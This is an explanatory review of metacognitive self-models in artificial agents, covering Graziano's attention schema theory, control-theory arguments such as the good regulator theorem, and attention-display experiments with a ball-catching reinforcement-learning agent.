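# Metacognitive self-models in artificial agents: does modelling one's own cognition improve the control of resources?

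## What it means for an agent to model its own cognition

Metacognition is thinking about thinking, as when a student notices that they haven't understood a page and rereads it. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and some AI researchers now want to build a version of it into artificial agents. These are programs that observe their surroundings, act on them and adjust to what happens. The researchers propose that an agent should have a model of its own internal workings and use it to allocate its limited attention and computing effort better.

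Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, describe a very simple agent of this sort that plays catch. A one-pixel ball falls down a field of ten by ten pixels over ten time steps, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row to catch it. Above that row, every pixel without the ball flickers on or off at random, so the ball is almost impossible to pick out. The noise disappears only inside a window of three by three pixels, which the agent can move one step at a time. If the window drifts off the ball, the agent has very little information for finding it again.

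Other agents have different limited resources. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, may have only ten attempts to divide among a set of hard maths problems, and each attempt it uses on a problem it can't solve leaves one fewer for a problem it could. To divide the attempts sensibly, it needs to estimate its own chances of solving each problem. Like the position of the window, this estimate concerns the agent itself rather than its task.

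### Describing a process and predicting it

A self-model here is an agent's representation of its own internal processes. It can have two parts. The descriptive part represents a process's current state, for example that the window is at the fourth column, third row. The predictive part represents the process's next state or its effect, for example that a step to the left will put the window over column three and make whatever is there clear.

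Wilterson and Graziano gave their agent only a description of its current attention, a second array of ten by ten pixels in which a black square marked the window's position. The array did not show how the window would move or that noise vanishes inside it, so the agent had to learn such things itself. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) later used a predictive version, in which the agent learned to forecast its own attention states.

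A world model instead represents the agent's surroundings. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a learned model of how the environment changes, which an agent can use for planning. In the game of catch, it would cover how the ball falls. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a set of criteria for evaluating language-model agents, uses "world model" more broadly and counts the self-model (capabilities, limits of knowledge, uncertainty) as one of its seven components, alongside knowledge of facts, tools and other agents. The classification matters less than the fact that an agent can model its surroundings without modelling itself: it could predict the ball perfectly and still have no record of where its own window is.

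Roboticists often use "self-model" to mean a model of the robot's body rather than its cognition. For example, *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a robot's predictions of how its own joints and trunk will move when its motors run.

A confidence score ("80% sure") comes closer, since it at least concerns the agent's own answer. But it is one number at one moment, and it leaves out how the agent reached the answer, whether a second attempt would go better, and how much doubling the time would improve the odds. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* rates the self-models of current language-model agents as fragmentary, consisting of this kind of single-step confidence.

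Van Duijn and colleagues point out that confidence scores can also be good in one respect, such as calibration, and poor in another, such as sensitivity. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so four in five of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. Sensitivity is how much higher its confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and gives each one 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which answers to check.

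### Monitoring and control

The usual framework for metacognition comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object-level, which carries out tasks such as memorising a list, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. In monitoring, information flows up and updates the meta-level's model, while in control it flows down and starts, continues or stops a process at the object-level. They compared monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. A person who only speaks learns nothing from the other end, so control needs monitoring to guide it. The requirement that the meta-level contain a model came from Conant and Ashby, whose 1970 "good regulator" theorem concerns what a controller must contain.

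Nelson and Narens describe a 1988 experiment by Nelson and Leonesio that shows how the loop between monitoring and control can fail. Students studied items at their own pace and were told to stay on each one until they were sure they would get it right on the coming test. They then recalled 49% of the items. They had monitored how well they knew each item and used that judgement to control when they stopped studying, but the judgement was far too optimistic, so they stopped too early.

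An agent can also monitor its cognition without controlling it. Nelson and Narens call a mechanism "spylike" if it has information about a system but no control over it. An artificial agent could similarly have an accurate self-model and act exactly as it would have without one. This is a real concern for language models, since van Duijn and colleagues judge the evidence for control to be weaker than the evidence for monitoring.

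Designs differ on where in an agent the meta-level should sit. Some add special modules on top of ordinary cognition. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same machinery for both, so that metacognition is ordinary reasoning about the agent's own processing. In one example, an agent is playing Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word. It retrieves "tripe" from memory, along with a signal that the word is uncommon. A second search finds no specific memory of the word being an answer, but returns a signal of strong familiarity. The agent reasons that an uncommon word would probably not feel so familiar unless it had been a Wordle answer before, and drops the guess. It has used information about the state of its own memory to decide what to do next.

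AI researchers often use the word "metacognition" more loosely than this. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that papers often apply it to a language model that simply reflects on its output and revises it. Readers can therefore infer little from the label alone about what an agent monitors or whether the monitoring changes anything.

### The attention schema

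The best-known proposal for a self-model of one particular process, attention, comes from Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton. He started from the body schema, the brain's running model of the body's shape, position and likely movements. Graziano and Webb (2015) explain in *The attention schema theory* that if the sensory nerves of an arm go numb and the arm is out of sight, the brain has trouble moving the arm accurately and even holding it in one place. The muscles still work, but the brain lacks up-to-date information about where the arm is.

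Graziano and Webb argue that the brain has to steer attention, as it has to steer the arm, and so would benefit from a model of it, which they call the attention schema. They treat attention as a competition among signals for the brain's limited computing resources, in which the winning signal gets deeper processing and has more influence on memory and behaviour. The schema would describe the current state of attention, how attention tends to shift and how it affects other processes. It would leave out neurons and electrical signals, because the brain does not need that detail to steer attention. They compare the schema to a cartoon sketch, and like a sketch it can be wrong. The second array in the game of catch is a simple attention schema that represents only a location.

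Graziano's theory also claims that subjective experience is what a brain attributes to itself based on this simplified model of attention. Researchers don't need to take a position on that claim to test experimentally whether such a model helps an agent control its attention, which is a separate engineering question.

### How researchers build and test such agents

The agent that plays catch learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule that turns a situation into an action) to collect more reward. It gains half a point on each time step when the window covers the ball and loses half a point when it does not. It also gains two points for a catch and loses two for a miss. It starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of connections in its network, and learns only from pixels and points,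 without being told the rules. Weights make up most of a network's parameters, and a network's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

Many later agents have a different kind of attention, the one in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a list of items, such as words or patches of an image. From each item it computes a key, which serves as a label, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. It also computes queries, which stand for what it currently needs. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is:

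Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. Softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. More weight on one item means less for the rest, and in that sense the items compete. This only loosely resembles human attention, because a standard transformer scores every item whatever the weights are, so concentrating its attention does not by itself save any computation. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention schema as a further layer of control, where trained weights route information in a fixed way, attention reroutes it from moment to moment, and the schema regulates the attention.

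Researchers can give an agent a ready-made self-model, as Wilterson and Graziano did, or train the agent to form one. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. An auxiliary loss adds a second objective alongside the main task. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) built an agent that looks for food and avoids predators, and added an auxiliary loss that penalised errors in predicting its own internal activity five steps ahead. Such a loss can alter the agent even if the predictions are never used, because learning to make them changes connections that the main task also uses.

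Researchers test what a component contributes by ablation, which means removing or disabling it and seeing how performance changes. Wilterson and Graziano blanked the second array in agents that had already trained with it, which tests whether those agents had come to depend on it. They also trained agents with the array blank from the start, which tests whether an agent can learn the game without it. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, note that a trained agent has never seen a blank input, so part of its failure in the first test may come from unfamiliarity. They therefore also scrambled the component's movements, so that the agent still received input but could learn nothing useful from it.

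Training also involves random starting weights and random events, so two runs of the same design can end with quite different scores. A random seed is the number that fixes these chance elements, and researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds to see how much the results vary. Wilterson and Graziano trained five agents per condition; Liu, Bolotta and colleagues used ten seeds; and Xie used twenty.

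An effect size expresses the difference between two designs relative to how much scores vary between runs. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by their standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average run of the better design beats about 69% of the other design's runs. With twenty independent runs of each design, chance alone will typically produce a d of around 0.3 in either direction, so moderate effects from small experiments deserve some suspicion.

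Adding self-monitoring modules can also improve performance simply by making the network larger. Xie's agent had about 26,700 parameters without its modules and about 38,400 with them fully connected, an increase of over 40%. A parameter-matched control tests for this effect by using a comparison agent of equal size that lacks the component under test. Xie's control had wider layers, no modules and 38,649 parameters.

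### Three questions to put to any result

Researchers usually test whether a self-model carries information about the process it represents by training a separate network, called a probe, to read the state of that process from the self-model. Piefke and colleagues did this for the position of the attention window. A probe that is too powerful can mislead, because it may compute the answer itself. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that an early study of a network trained on Othello moves faced this doubt until simpler probes also recovered the board from the network. The information in the self-model may also be redundant. In the game of catch, a clear patch in a field of noise already shows, at least roughly, where the window is.

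A probe cannot show whether the agent uses that information, since it would succeed just as well on Nelson and Narens's spy. To find out, researchers have to ablate the self-model, scramble it, or change its output, and see whether the agent's choices shift. Xie changed the output, altering each monitoring signal by a fixed amount and measuring how much the probabilities of the agent's actions changed.

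The agent should also be compared with an equally large one that has no self-model. An agent may rely heavily on its self-model and still gain nothing from having it, if an agent of the same size can reach the same score another way. Agents with self-models may have other advantages too. The second array in the game of catch gives the agent extra information, an auxiliary loss adds a training signal, and a language model that checks its own answers uses extra computation. A fully fair comparison would give the other agent as much of each, so that it lacked only the self-knowledge.

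## The argument that a controller needs a model of what it controls

The main theoretical case for self-models comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state. A thermostat is a controller, or regulator, and so is whatever part of an agent moves its attention. If every good regulator had to contain a model of the thing it regulates, then an agent that controls its attention well would have to contain a model of its attention. Supporters usually base this claim on two results from the 1970s, both of which prove less than their names suggest.

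### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator and a system that jointly determine an outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The system, S, is the motion of the bird and the gun, the regulator, R, is the activity in the hunter's brain, and the outcome, Z, is a hit or a miss. They measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is a measure of its unpredictability:

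H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

An outcome that never varies has an entropy of zero. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90/10 split has about 0.47 bits. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower outcome entropy.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's state, R = h(S). To prove it, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting towards whichever of the two is already more common overall. This is impossible, because an optimal regulator already minimises that entropy. So all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of them and drop the rest without changing the outcome, which leaves exactly one action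 per state.

Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". They concluded that model-making had become compulsory, and that the brain must model its environment to regulate it. They acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but dismissed those as unnecessarily complex.

The argument's weak point is its definition of "model". Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so that every putt rolls into the hole. The simplest optimal golfer holds the putter at one fixed angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. A constant is a function of any variable, so by the theorem's definition the putter's angle models the hole's location. Something similar can happen in practice, as when the monitoring signals in Xie's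 predator-avoiding agents collapsed until they barely varied. Thobani also points out that low entropy need not mean success, since a hunter who always misses has a perfectly predictable outcome.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also points out that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's true state, and so implicitly assumes perfect knowledge of that state. A regulator that copied its input to its output would then count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. But people usually build models because the state is hidden and they have to infer it from partial evidence.

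### The internal model principle

In 1976, Francis and Wonham published a more demanding result from engineering, the internal model principle. A car's cruise control illustrates it. Suppose the controller sets the extra throttle in proportion to how far the car is below its target speed. On a long, even hill the car constantly needs extra throttle, but this controller supplies it only while the car is too slow, so the car never fully returns to its target speed. A better controller adds up the error over time. It keeps opening the throttle until the error is gone and then holds it there, because its running total stays constant without further input, just as the slope does. On a road that rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need a component that oscillated at the same rate.

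Wonham (2018) states the general principle in two parts. If a controller uses error feedback and regulates perfectly, it contains an internal model. If a controller regulates perfectly and continues to do so after small changes in the system, it must use error feedback and contain an internal model.

According to Thobani, the 2018 version assumes that the source of the disturbances determines the states of the controller and of the "plant", the thing being controlled. It also assumes that the source's starting state can be worked out from the controller's history. The system must eventually reach the desired states and stay there, and from then on the controller must run on its own, with each of its states determining the next. These assumptions imply that each state of the source corresponds to a different state of the controller, so the controller can't be a constant like the putter. In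 *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from closely related assumptions and find one of them hard to motivate.

Thobani argues that even this stricter definition counts too many things as models. The suspension spring on a bicycle has a different length for each height of the ground under the wheel, and on suitable terrain it meets all the conditions. But the spring only reacts to the ground beneath it, and nobody could use it to predict what the bicycle will hit next. Requiring the controller to be causally cut off from the disturbance doesn't solve the problem, because Thobani can then construct a case in which a rock on a beach "models" the waves. The rock needs only an internal clock, such as steady radioactive decay, and a resting place that depends on the first wave. With enough freedom in how to group the rock's states,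 someone can always match them to the waves. Thobani concludes that a real model has to yield predictions that the agent can use to guide its actions.

### From control theory to attention

The papers on the attention schema quickly apply this argument to attention. Wilterson and Graziano write that "any good controller requires a model of the thing it controls", call this a general principle in engineering, and note that research on attention has mostly ignored it. Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, write more cautiously that a control system "benefits from an internal model". They cite a textbook on model predictive control, a method in which engineers choose to include a model. This supports the view that models are useful, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

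The stronger version does not follow from the good regulator theorem. Suppose an agent moves an attention window along a strip of numbered squares to follow a moving target. It can see both the window and the target, and it steps the window right if the target is to the right, left if the target is to the left, and otherwise keeps it still. This works very well if the target moves no faster than the window. The agent's action is a function of the state, so the agent is a "model" in Conant and Ashby's sense. But it neither stores nor predicts anything about the window. You can't even tell where the window is from the agent's actions, since the agent steps right both when the window is at 2 with the target at 5 and when the window is at 7 with the target at 9. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem without having anything like Graziano's attention schema.

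The internal model principle fits the argument even less well, because it requires a model of the source of the disturbances. For cruise control, that source is the hill, not the engine. In a tracking task, the disturbances come from the moving target, and attention is the plant, the system being controlled. The principle would therefore require the agent to model the target's motion rather than its own attention.

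### Repairs to the theorem

Wentworth's repair does require something that deserves the name of a model. In his version, information arrives in two batches, and the regulator must decide what to remember from the first batch before it sees the second. He proves that its memory must hold exactly the posterior distribution over the system's states, meaning the probabilities that it should assign to them given the first batch. The proof needs four conditions:

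- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives at different times, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it acts.
- Memory is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can.
- The later information can change the task in many ways, so that for any two different posteriors there is some case in which the best action differs.

These conditions indicate when an agent would need a stored estimate of its attention. Suppose the agent cannot see where its attention window is when it has to act, and the target may appear anywhere. Two different beliefs about the window's position will then require different moves in at least some cases, so the agent's memory must distinguish between them. If the agent can see the window's position when it acts, it doesn't need to remember it. Even where the result applies, it determines only what the memory must contain, so the estimate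 could be spread across a whole network rather than held in a separate module. Trained networks are also rarely optimal and rarely store as little as possible, so the theorem can suggest what they will store but cannot guarantee it.

Other papers have widened the original result. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the assumption that the system and the regulator fully determine the outcome, so chance can also affect it. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) proves that a robot's internal states will mirror the structure of its environment if they satisfy a condition called sufficiency, which the paper interprets as the limiting case of minimising surprise. Sufficiency is already close to perfect prediction, so it is less remarkable that a model follows from it.

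In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider agents that see only part of their surroundings. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it keeps itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment. In this interpretation, each internal state of the agent stands for a set of states the environment might be in. After the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, its new set must include every state still possible given the old set, the action and the reading.

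Because the theorem is so general, the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem applies to a doorstop, which regulates a door but has only one internal state and therefore one unchanging belief, roughly that things are fine and will stay fine. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They treat the model as partly the observer's choice rather than purely a property of the agent, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

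Their theorem also covers agents that regulate their own internal states, but the model it yields is still of the environment rather than of the agent itself. Under the theorem, an animal that keeps its temperature steady has beliefs about the weather. An observer could redraw the boundary so that the attention window counts as part of the controller's environment. The controller would then have beliefs about attention, but the theorem allows those beliefs to be as empty as the doorstop's.

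So none of these theorems shows that agents in general must have an attention schema. Whether a model of attention often helps is still an open question.

### Can a self-model add anything?

There is an objection to the modest claim as well. Call the activity inside an agent's network its hidden state, h, and suppose the agent computes a self-model, m = f(h), from it. If the agent chooses its actions using both, some other policy could choose exactly the same actions using h alone, by working out f(h) along the way:

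π(h, m) = π(h, f(h)) = π′(h)

Information theory gives the same result as an inequality. For any quantity X, such as the position of the attention window,

I(X; m) ≤ I(X; h)

where I is the amount of information that one variable carries about another. A self-model that an agent computes from its own hidden state therefore can't contain anything about X that the hidden state lacked. On this view the self-model is redundant.

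One reply is that information can be present and still be hard to use. A ship's log may record every heading and speed since port, which is enough to calculate the ship's position, but a navigator still marks the position on a chart to avoid redoing the calculation at every turn. Similarly, the policy π′ may exist even though a small network can't learn it in the time available. Wilterson and Graziano make this reply about their ball-catching agent, whose visual input already shows, at least implicitly, where its window is. They accept that a larger agent, or one with much more training, might manage without the separate display. If they are right, the benefit of a self-model should shrink as networks get bigger and train for longer. Another reply is that the inequality takes the hidden state as given, although an auxiliary loss can change it.

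Another reply concerns agents that can't observe their own state directly. Engineers can give such an agent a readout that comes from outside the hidden state, and the inequality then no longer applies. This is a sound reason to add a readout, but the agent is benefiting from a new sensor, as it might from a better camera.

A simple case shows how much such a readout can help. A window starts at a known place on a long strip, and the agent commands it nine times to move one step to the right. If commands always succeed, an agent that remembers them knows that the window is nine steps to the right of its starting place, and it would learn nothing new from a readout.

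Now suppose that each command succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and that the window stays put when a command fails. The chance that all nine commands succeed is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so an agent that assumes they all worked will usually be wrong about where its window is. An agent that knows the failure rate does better by guessing that the window moved seven steps or eight, which are equally likely, and either guess is right about 30% of the time. A readout gives the exact position, which removes the roughly 2.3 bits of uncertainty that remain when the agent knows only its commands and the failure rate.

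Knowing how often commands fail is a small predictive self-model, while the readout of the window's position is a descriptive one. Knowing the failure rate helps somewhat here, but the readout helps much more. If the agent could see the window's position clearly in its visual input, the readout would be redundant again, however often the commands failed.

### Attention without awareness in people

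Graziano's group has also looked for signs of an attention schema in people. People can attend to a stimulus without being aware of it. Because the theory ties awareness to the schema, it predicts that the brain will control attention less well in such cases.

Webb, Kean and Graziano tested this in three experiments. In the first, 75 people saw a white spot flash for about 50 milliseconds to the left or right of centre, followed by rings that masked it. People reported seeing the spot on 80% of trials when there was a longer gap before the rings, and on 30% when there was no gap. They then judged the tilt of a line on one side of the screen. Faster responses when the line was on the same side as the spot would show that the spot had drawn their attention.

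The spot drew about as much attention overall in both conditions, but attention changed differently over time. When the timing let people see the spot, their attention to it stayed fairly steady over the 600 milliseconds after it appeared. Attention fluctuated markedly when the timing hid the spot, and at 270 milliseconds it was stronger than in the visible condition. This result is hard to explain if the hidden spot was just a weaker signal.

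In the second experiment, 75 new participants did not have to report the spot, so it no longer mattered to the task. People normally suppress attention to an irrelevant flash shortly after it appears. The participants did so at 485 milliseconds when the timing made the spot visible, but not when the timing hid it. The third experiment used 26 people and a single faint dot. The dot's contrast affected attention more when people were sure they had not seen it than when they were sure they had.

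All three results fit the predictions, but they support the theory only indirectly. The experimenters varied or recorded awareness, and only the theory connects awareness to a model of attention. In the first two experiments, changing the timing of the mask may also have altered how the brain processed the spot in other ways. In the third, the researchers sorted trials by what people reported, so some other difference between the trials could explain both the awareness and the attention. Webb and colleagues say that the results do not prove the theory. They also discuss a simpler explanation, that people who are aware of a stimulus can consciously decide how much attention to pay it. They consider this unlikely for the second and third experiments, which involved responses that are normally automatic or very fast.

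The experiments suggest a design worth trying in machines, but they can't show that it would help there. A brain may need a simplified model of attention because it has no direct access to the details of its own processing, whereas a programmer can copy a transformer's attention weights exactly and feed them to any other part of the network. The human results are more useful for deciding what to measure. Besides recording whether an agent completes its task, researchers can check whether its attention stays on a target and whether it can move away from a distraction.

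## Showing an agent where its own attention is

Control theory leaves open how often a model of attention helps an agent control its attention, so researchers have tested this on trained agents. In the simplest test, Wilterson and Graziano trained agents on their game of catch with and without a self-model, which was only a second array of pixels showing the agent where its attention window was. Piefke and colleagues later replaced this display with a movable square that the agent could use in any way, and they varied the noise to find out when the square helped.

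### The game and the learner

The ball is always a black pixel. In Wilterson and Graziano's version, each of the other pixels outside the window also has a 50% chance of being black, and this noise changes at each time step. A ball outside the window is therefore one of about forty black pixels.

The ball starts in a random column of the top row and ends in a random column of the bottom row. It falls diagonally until it is directly above its end point, then drops straight down. Its early path doesn't show when it will straighten out, so the agent can't work out the landing place in the first few steps and then stop watching.

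Each game starts with the window on the ball, which Wilterson and Graziano compare to a sudden flash capturing a person's attention. After that, the agent has to steer the window, which it can move in any of eight directions. The agent's paddle is three pixels wide and moves along a row that has no noise.

A perfect game earns 7 points, 5 for tracking the ball and 2 for catching it. An agent that keeps its window on the ball for h of the ten steps gains 0.5h points and loses 0.5(10 − h), for a tracking score of h − 5. A tracking score of 3.5 therefore means the window was on the ball for 8.5 steps.

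The agent learns by deep Q-learning, using a network with three layers of 200 units. For each action a that it could take in a situation s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After it receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next possible actions a′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. One time in five during training, the agent picks an action at random, so that it keeps discovering what other moves do.

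Wilterson and Graziano also gave the agent a memory. At each step its network received every frame of the current game so far, because a single frame cannot show which way the ball is moving. Piefke and colleagues left this memory out, which affects how to interpret their results.

Wilterson and Graziano trained the agent for 1,500 rounds of 100 games each. After each round, the agent played 200 test games with learning turned off. They repeated the procedure five times, starting from new random weights each time.

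### With and without the display

In the first experiment, the agents trained with both the window and the display working. Their tracking scores rose from below zero to about 3.5 out of 5, and their catching scores to about 0.8 out of 2. Since a catch earns two points and a miss loses two, a score of 0.8 means they caught about 70% of the balls.

Wilterson and Graziano then checked that the agents were using the window by filling it, in some test games, with the same noise as everything else. Both scores fell well below normal. They also tested whether the agents simply benefited from less noise. The window removes four or five black pixels on average, so they instead removed five noise pixels from random places across the whole field. Tracking then peaked at only about 0.5, so the window helped because the agents could aim it.

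In the second experiment, agents that had trained with the display played test games with it blanked. They could still move the window, and it still cleared the noise, but both scores fell sharply, so these agents had clearly come to depend on the display.

Wilterson and Graziano call the third experiment the central one. They left the display blank from the first training game, so that the agents could learn another way to play. After 150,000 games, the tracking score was only about 0.4, or 5.4 steps on the ball. That is less than one step better than a window that moved straight down in every game regardless of the ball, which would stay on it for about 4.5 steps and score about −0.5. Without a display, the agents did about as badly as agents that had one but whose windows cleared no noise.

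The five agents in each condition had nearly the same score, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the three-point gap between the conditions. The agents without a display also had a network that was no smaller, although the weights that read a blank array have no effect.

Wilterson and Graziano argue that the agent needed the display's description of its attention to effectively learn the predictive part of its self-model, such as how a move will shift the window. That is plausible, but they did not measure what the agents could predict about their attention. The scores directly show only that the display made the game much easier to learn.

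### Was the information already there?

Wilterson and Graziano argue that an agent without a display still has complete information about the window's position, because the clear patch in the noise provides it. This is their reply to the objection that such an agent fails simply because it lacks information it needs. They concede that a larger or longer-trained network might not need the display. They add that the display could even have slowed learning, since it gave a small network another hundred inputs to process.

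Their reply is a little too strong if the agent looks at one frame at a time. The three-by-three patch of pixels one column to the left of the window shares six pixels with it. The other three are noise, and there is a one in eight chance (0.5³) that all three are off, which makes the patch look as clear as the window. A window away from the edges has four such neighbours (left, right, above and below). The chance that at least one of them looks equally clear is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41%, so even a perfect observer would often be unsure where the window was.

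Wilterson and Graziano's agent could use earlier frames to help locate its attention window. But its memory held no record of its moves, and one move in five during training was random, so it could not reliably find the window by adding up its own commands. Without the display, it had to pick the window out of the noise in each frame and check the result against earlier frames. The display made this unnecessary and removed any remaining uncertainty about the window's position.

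The display may also have helped the agent find the ball. The window always starts on the ball, so the first frame of the display shows, without noise, roughly where the ball begins. As long as the tracking goes well, the window's position also remains a good guess at the ball's. Wilterson and Graziano stress that the display contains no information about the ball, and it does not depict one, but some of the benefit could still come from better information about the surroundings rather than about the agent. A display that showed the window's starting place and then froze would help to separate the two, but none of their three experiments included one.

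### A square the agent can use as it likes

Wilterson and Graziano built the self-model and linked it to the window, so their experiments can't show whether an agent would form one on its own. Piefke and colleagues tested this by removing the link. Their agent also has a second array containing a black square of three by three pixels. The square starts each game at the window's position, and the agent then moves it separately from the window. The rewards don't depend on where the square goes.

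They simplified the game further by letting the window and the square each move only down, down and to the left, or down and to the right, so both descend one row every step. The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation, a newer method in which one network chooses the actions while a second estimates how much reward to expect. The first network has four layers and the second has three, with 1,000 units in each layer. Perfect tracking earns 4 points here, and a catch again earns 2.

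Piefke and colleagues compared five conditions at 50% noise. The percentages in the table follow from their average scores.

| Condition | Tracking score | Steps on the ball | Catching score | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent controls the square | 3.74 | 97% | 1.73 | 93% |
| Square fixed to the window | 3.73 | 97% | 1.77 | 94% |
| Square moves at random in tests | 0.93 | 62% | −0.03 | 49% |
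| Square removed in tests | −0.82 | 40% | −0.89 | 28% |
| Agent trained without a square | −0.39 | 45% | −0.84 | 29% |

The agent that controlled its own square played very well, but its scores collapsed when the square moved at random or disappeared. Piefke and colleagues also trained an agent without a square for as many rounds as the successful agent had needed. It caught about as many balls as a paddle covering three of the ten columns would catch by chance.

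Removing the square hurt the agent's performance more than moving it at random, probably in part because the agent was unfamiliar with an empty array. A randomly moving square also still gives the agent some useful information, because it starts on the window and descends with it, so it is always in the right row and often close to the right column. The drop from 3.74 to 0.93 may therefore understate how much the agent relied on the square.

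The hard-wired square, which always showed the window's exact position, gave no better results than the square the agent moved itself. But both agents scored close to the maximum, so neither could have scored much higher. An exact display might have some advantage in a harder game.

### What the square reveals about the window

The agent could score well without using the square to keep track of its attention, so Piefke and colleagues trained probes to read the window's position from different inputs. Each probe was as large as the network that chose the agent's actions, to indicate how much the agent might be able to extract. The window's centre had 64 possible locations, so guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

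Such a probe identified the right location 60% of the time from the noisy image alone. This fits the calculation above, in which a single frame often leaves the position in doubt. Accuracy rose to 81% with both the image and the square, so the square contained information about the window that the probe could not get from the image.

Accuracy from the square alone was 61%, but much of that came from the set-up. The square starts in the right place and always shows the right row, so accuracy was still 40% when it moved randomly. The agent's learned movements added the other 21 percentage points. When Piefke and colleagues asked only for the column, which guessing would get right 12.5% of the time, accuracy was almost unchanged at 60% with the learned movements and 40% with random ones.

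In a typical game, the square drifted away from the window's column, and no fixed rule translated one column into the other. Piefke and colleagues describe the square as giving hints. The image already narrows the window's position to a few candidates, and a hint is often enough to choose between them. They suggest that an attention schema in the brain might be similarly partial, leaving out whatever the brain can already tell from its senses.

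### When an agent's own attention is hard to find

Piefke and colleagues trained more agents at noise levels of 0%, 25%, 75% and 100%. At each level, they measured the square's usefulness by how many points the agent lost when the square moved at random. The loss was greatest at 50% noise and smaller at both extremes.

At 100% noise, everything outside the window is black, so the agent can see the window without a square to mark it. With no noise, the agent cannot see the window in the image, but it can see the ball. A trained agent keeps its window on the ball, so the ball's position presumably indicates where the window is.

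The table extends the earlier calculation to all five levels. For each level, it shows the chance that at least one of the four neighbouring patches looks as clear as the window, alongside the number of epochs (rounds of training) that each agent needed.

| Noise | Chance that a neighbouring patch looks as clear | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 379 |
| 25% | 89% | 11,486 |
| 50% | 41% | 5,797 |
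| 75% | 6% | 5,090 |
| 100% | 0% | 222 |

Except in the noiseless game, where the ball is never hidden, the agents took longer to train when the window was harder to find. The relationship is loose, since the agents at 50% and 75% noise needed similar amounts of training despite very different odds of confusion. Noise also affects how hard the ball is to see, so the window's visibility can't be the only cause.

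Piefke and colleagues measured how hard the window was to find by comparing how accurately a network located it with and without the square. The difference was greatest at 25% noise. They conclude that a self-model of attention is useful to the extent that the agent can't infer the state of its attention from what it sees.

Their evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because they trained only one agent per noise level, and a lucky or unlucky run could have shifted either peak. The confidence intervals they report don't account for this. For example, the interval for the tracking score of 3.74 runs from 3.70 to 3.79, but it describes how much the score varies over 2,000 games played by the same trained agent. A second agent trained the same way might score well outside it.

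Their measure of difficulty also depends partly on the square. If an agent learned a poor way of moving its square, adding the square would improve the location estimates very little, and the window would count as easy to find. The agent would also lose little when its square moved at random, so the square would count as being of little use. The two measures would therefore tend to rise and fall together even if the visibility of the window had no effect. A measure based on the image alone would avoid this problem.

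Piefke and colleagues say they trained every agent until its average reward passed 5.95 out of 6, but in the 2,000 new games at 50% noise, the agent's two scores add up to only 5.47. They do not explain the drop. It is much too small to account for the gap between agents with and without a square, but it is a reason to be cautious about small differences in the scores.

### A self-model or a memory?

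Piefke and colleagues removed the memory of earlier frames to save computation, so their agent chose each action from the current frame alone. The square was the only thing the agent could freely set at one step and read at the next, so it may have served as a memory, and not necessarily for information about attention. Piefke and colleagues don't suggest this, but they say that an explicit memory might reduce the need for a schema, and that a recurrent network, which passes information internally from one step to the next, might develop such a memory.

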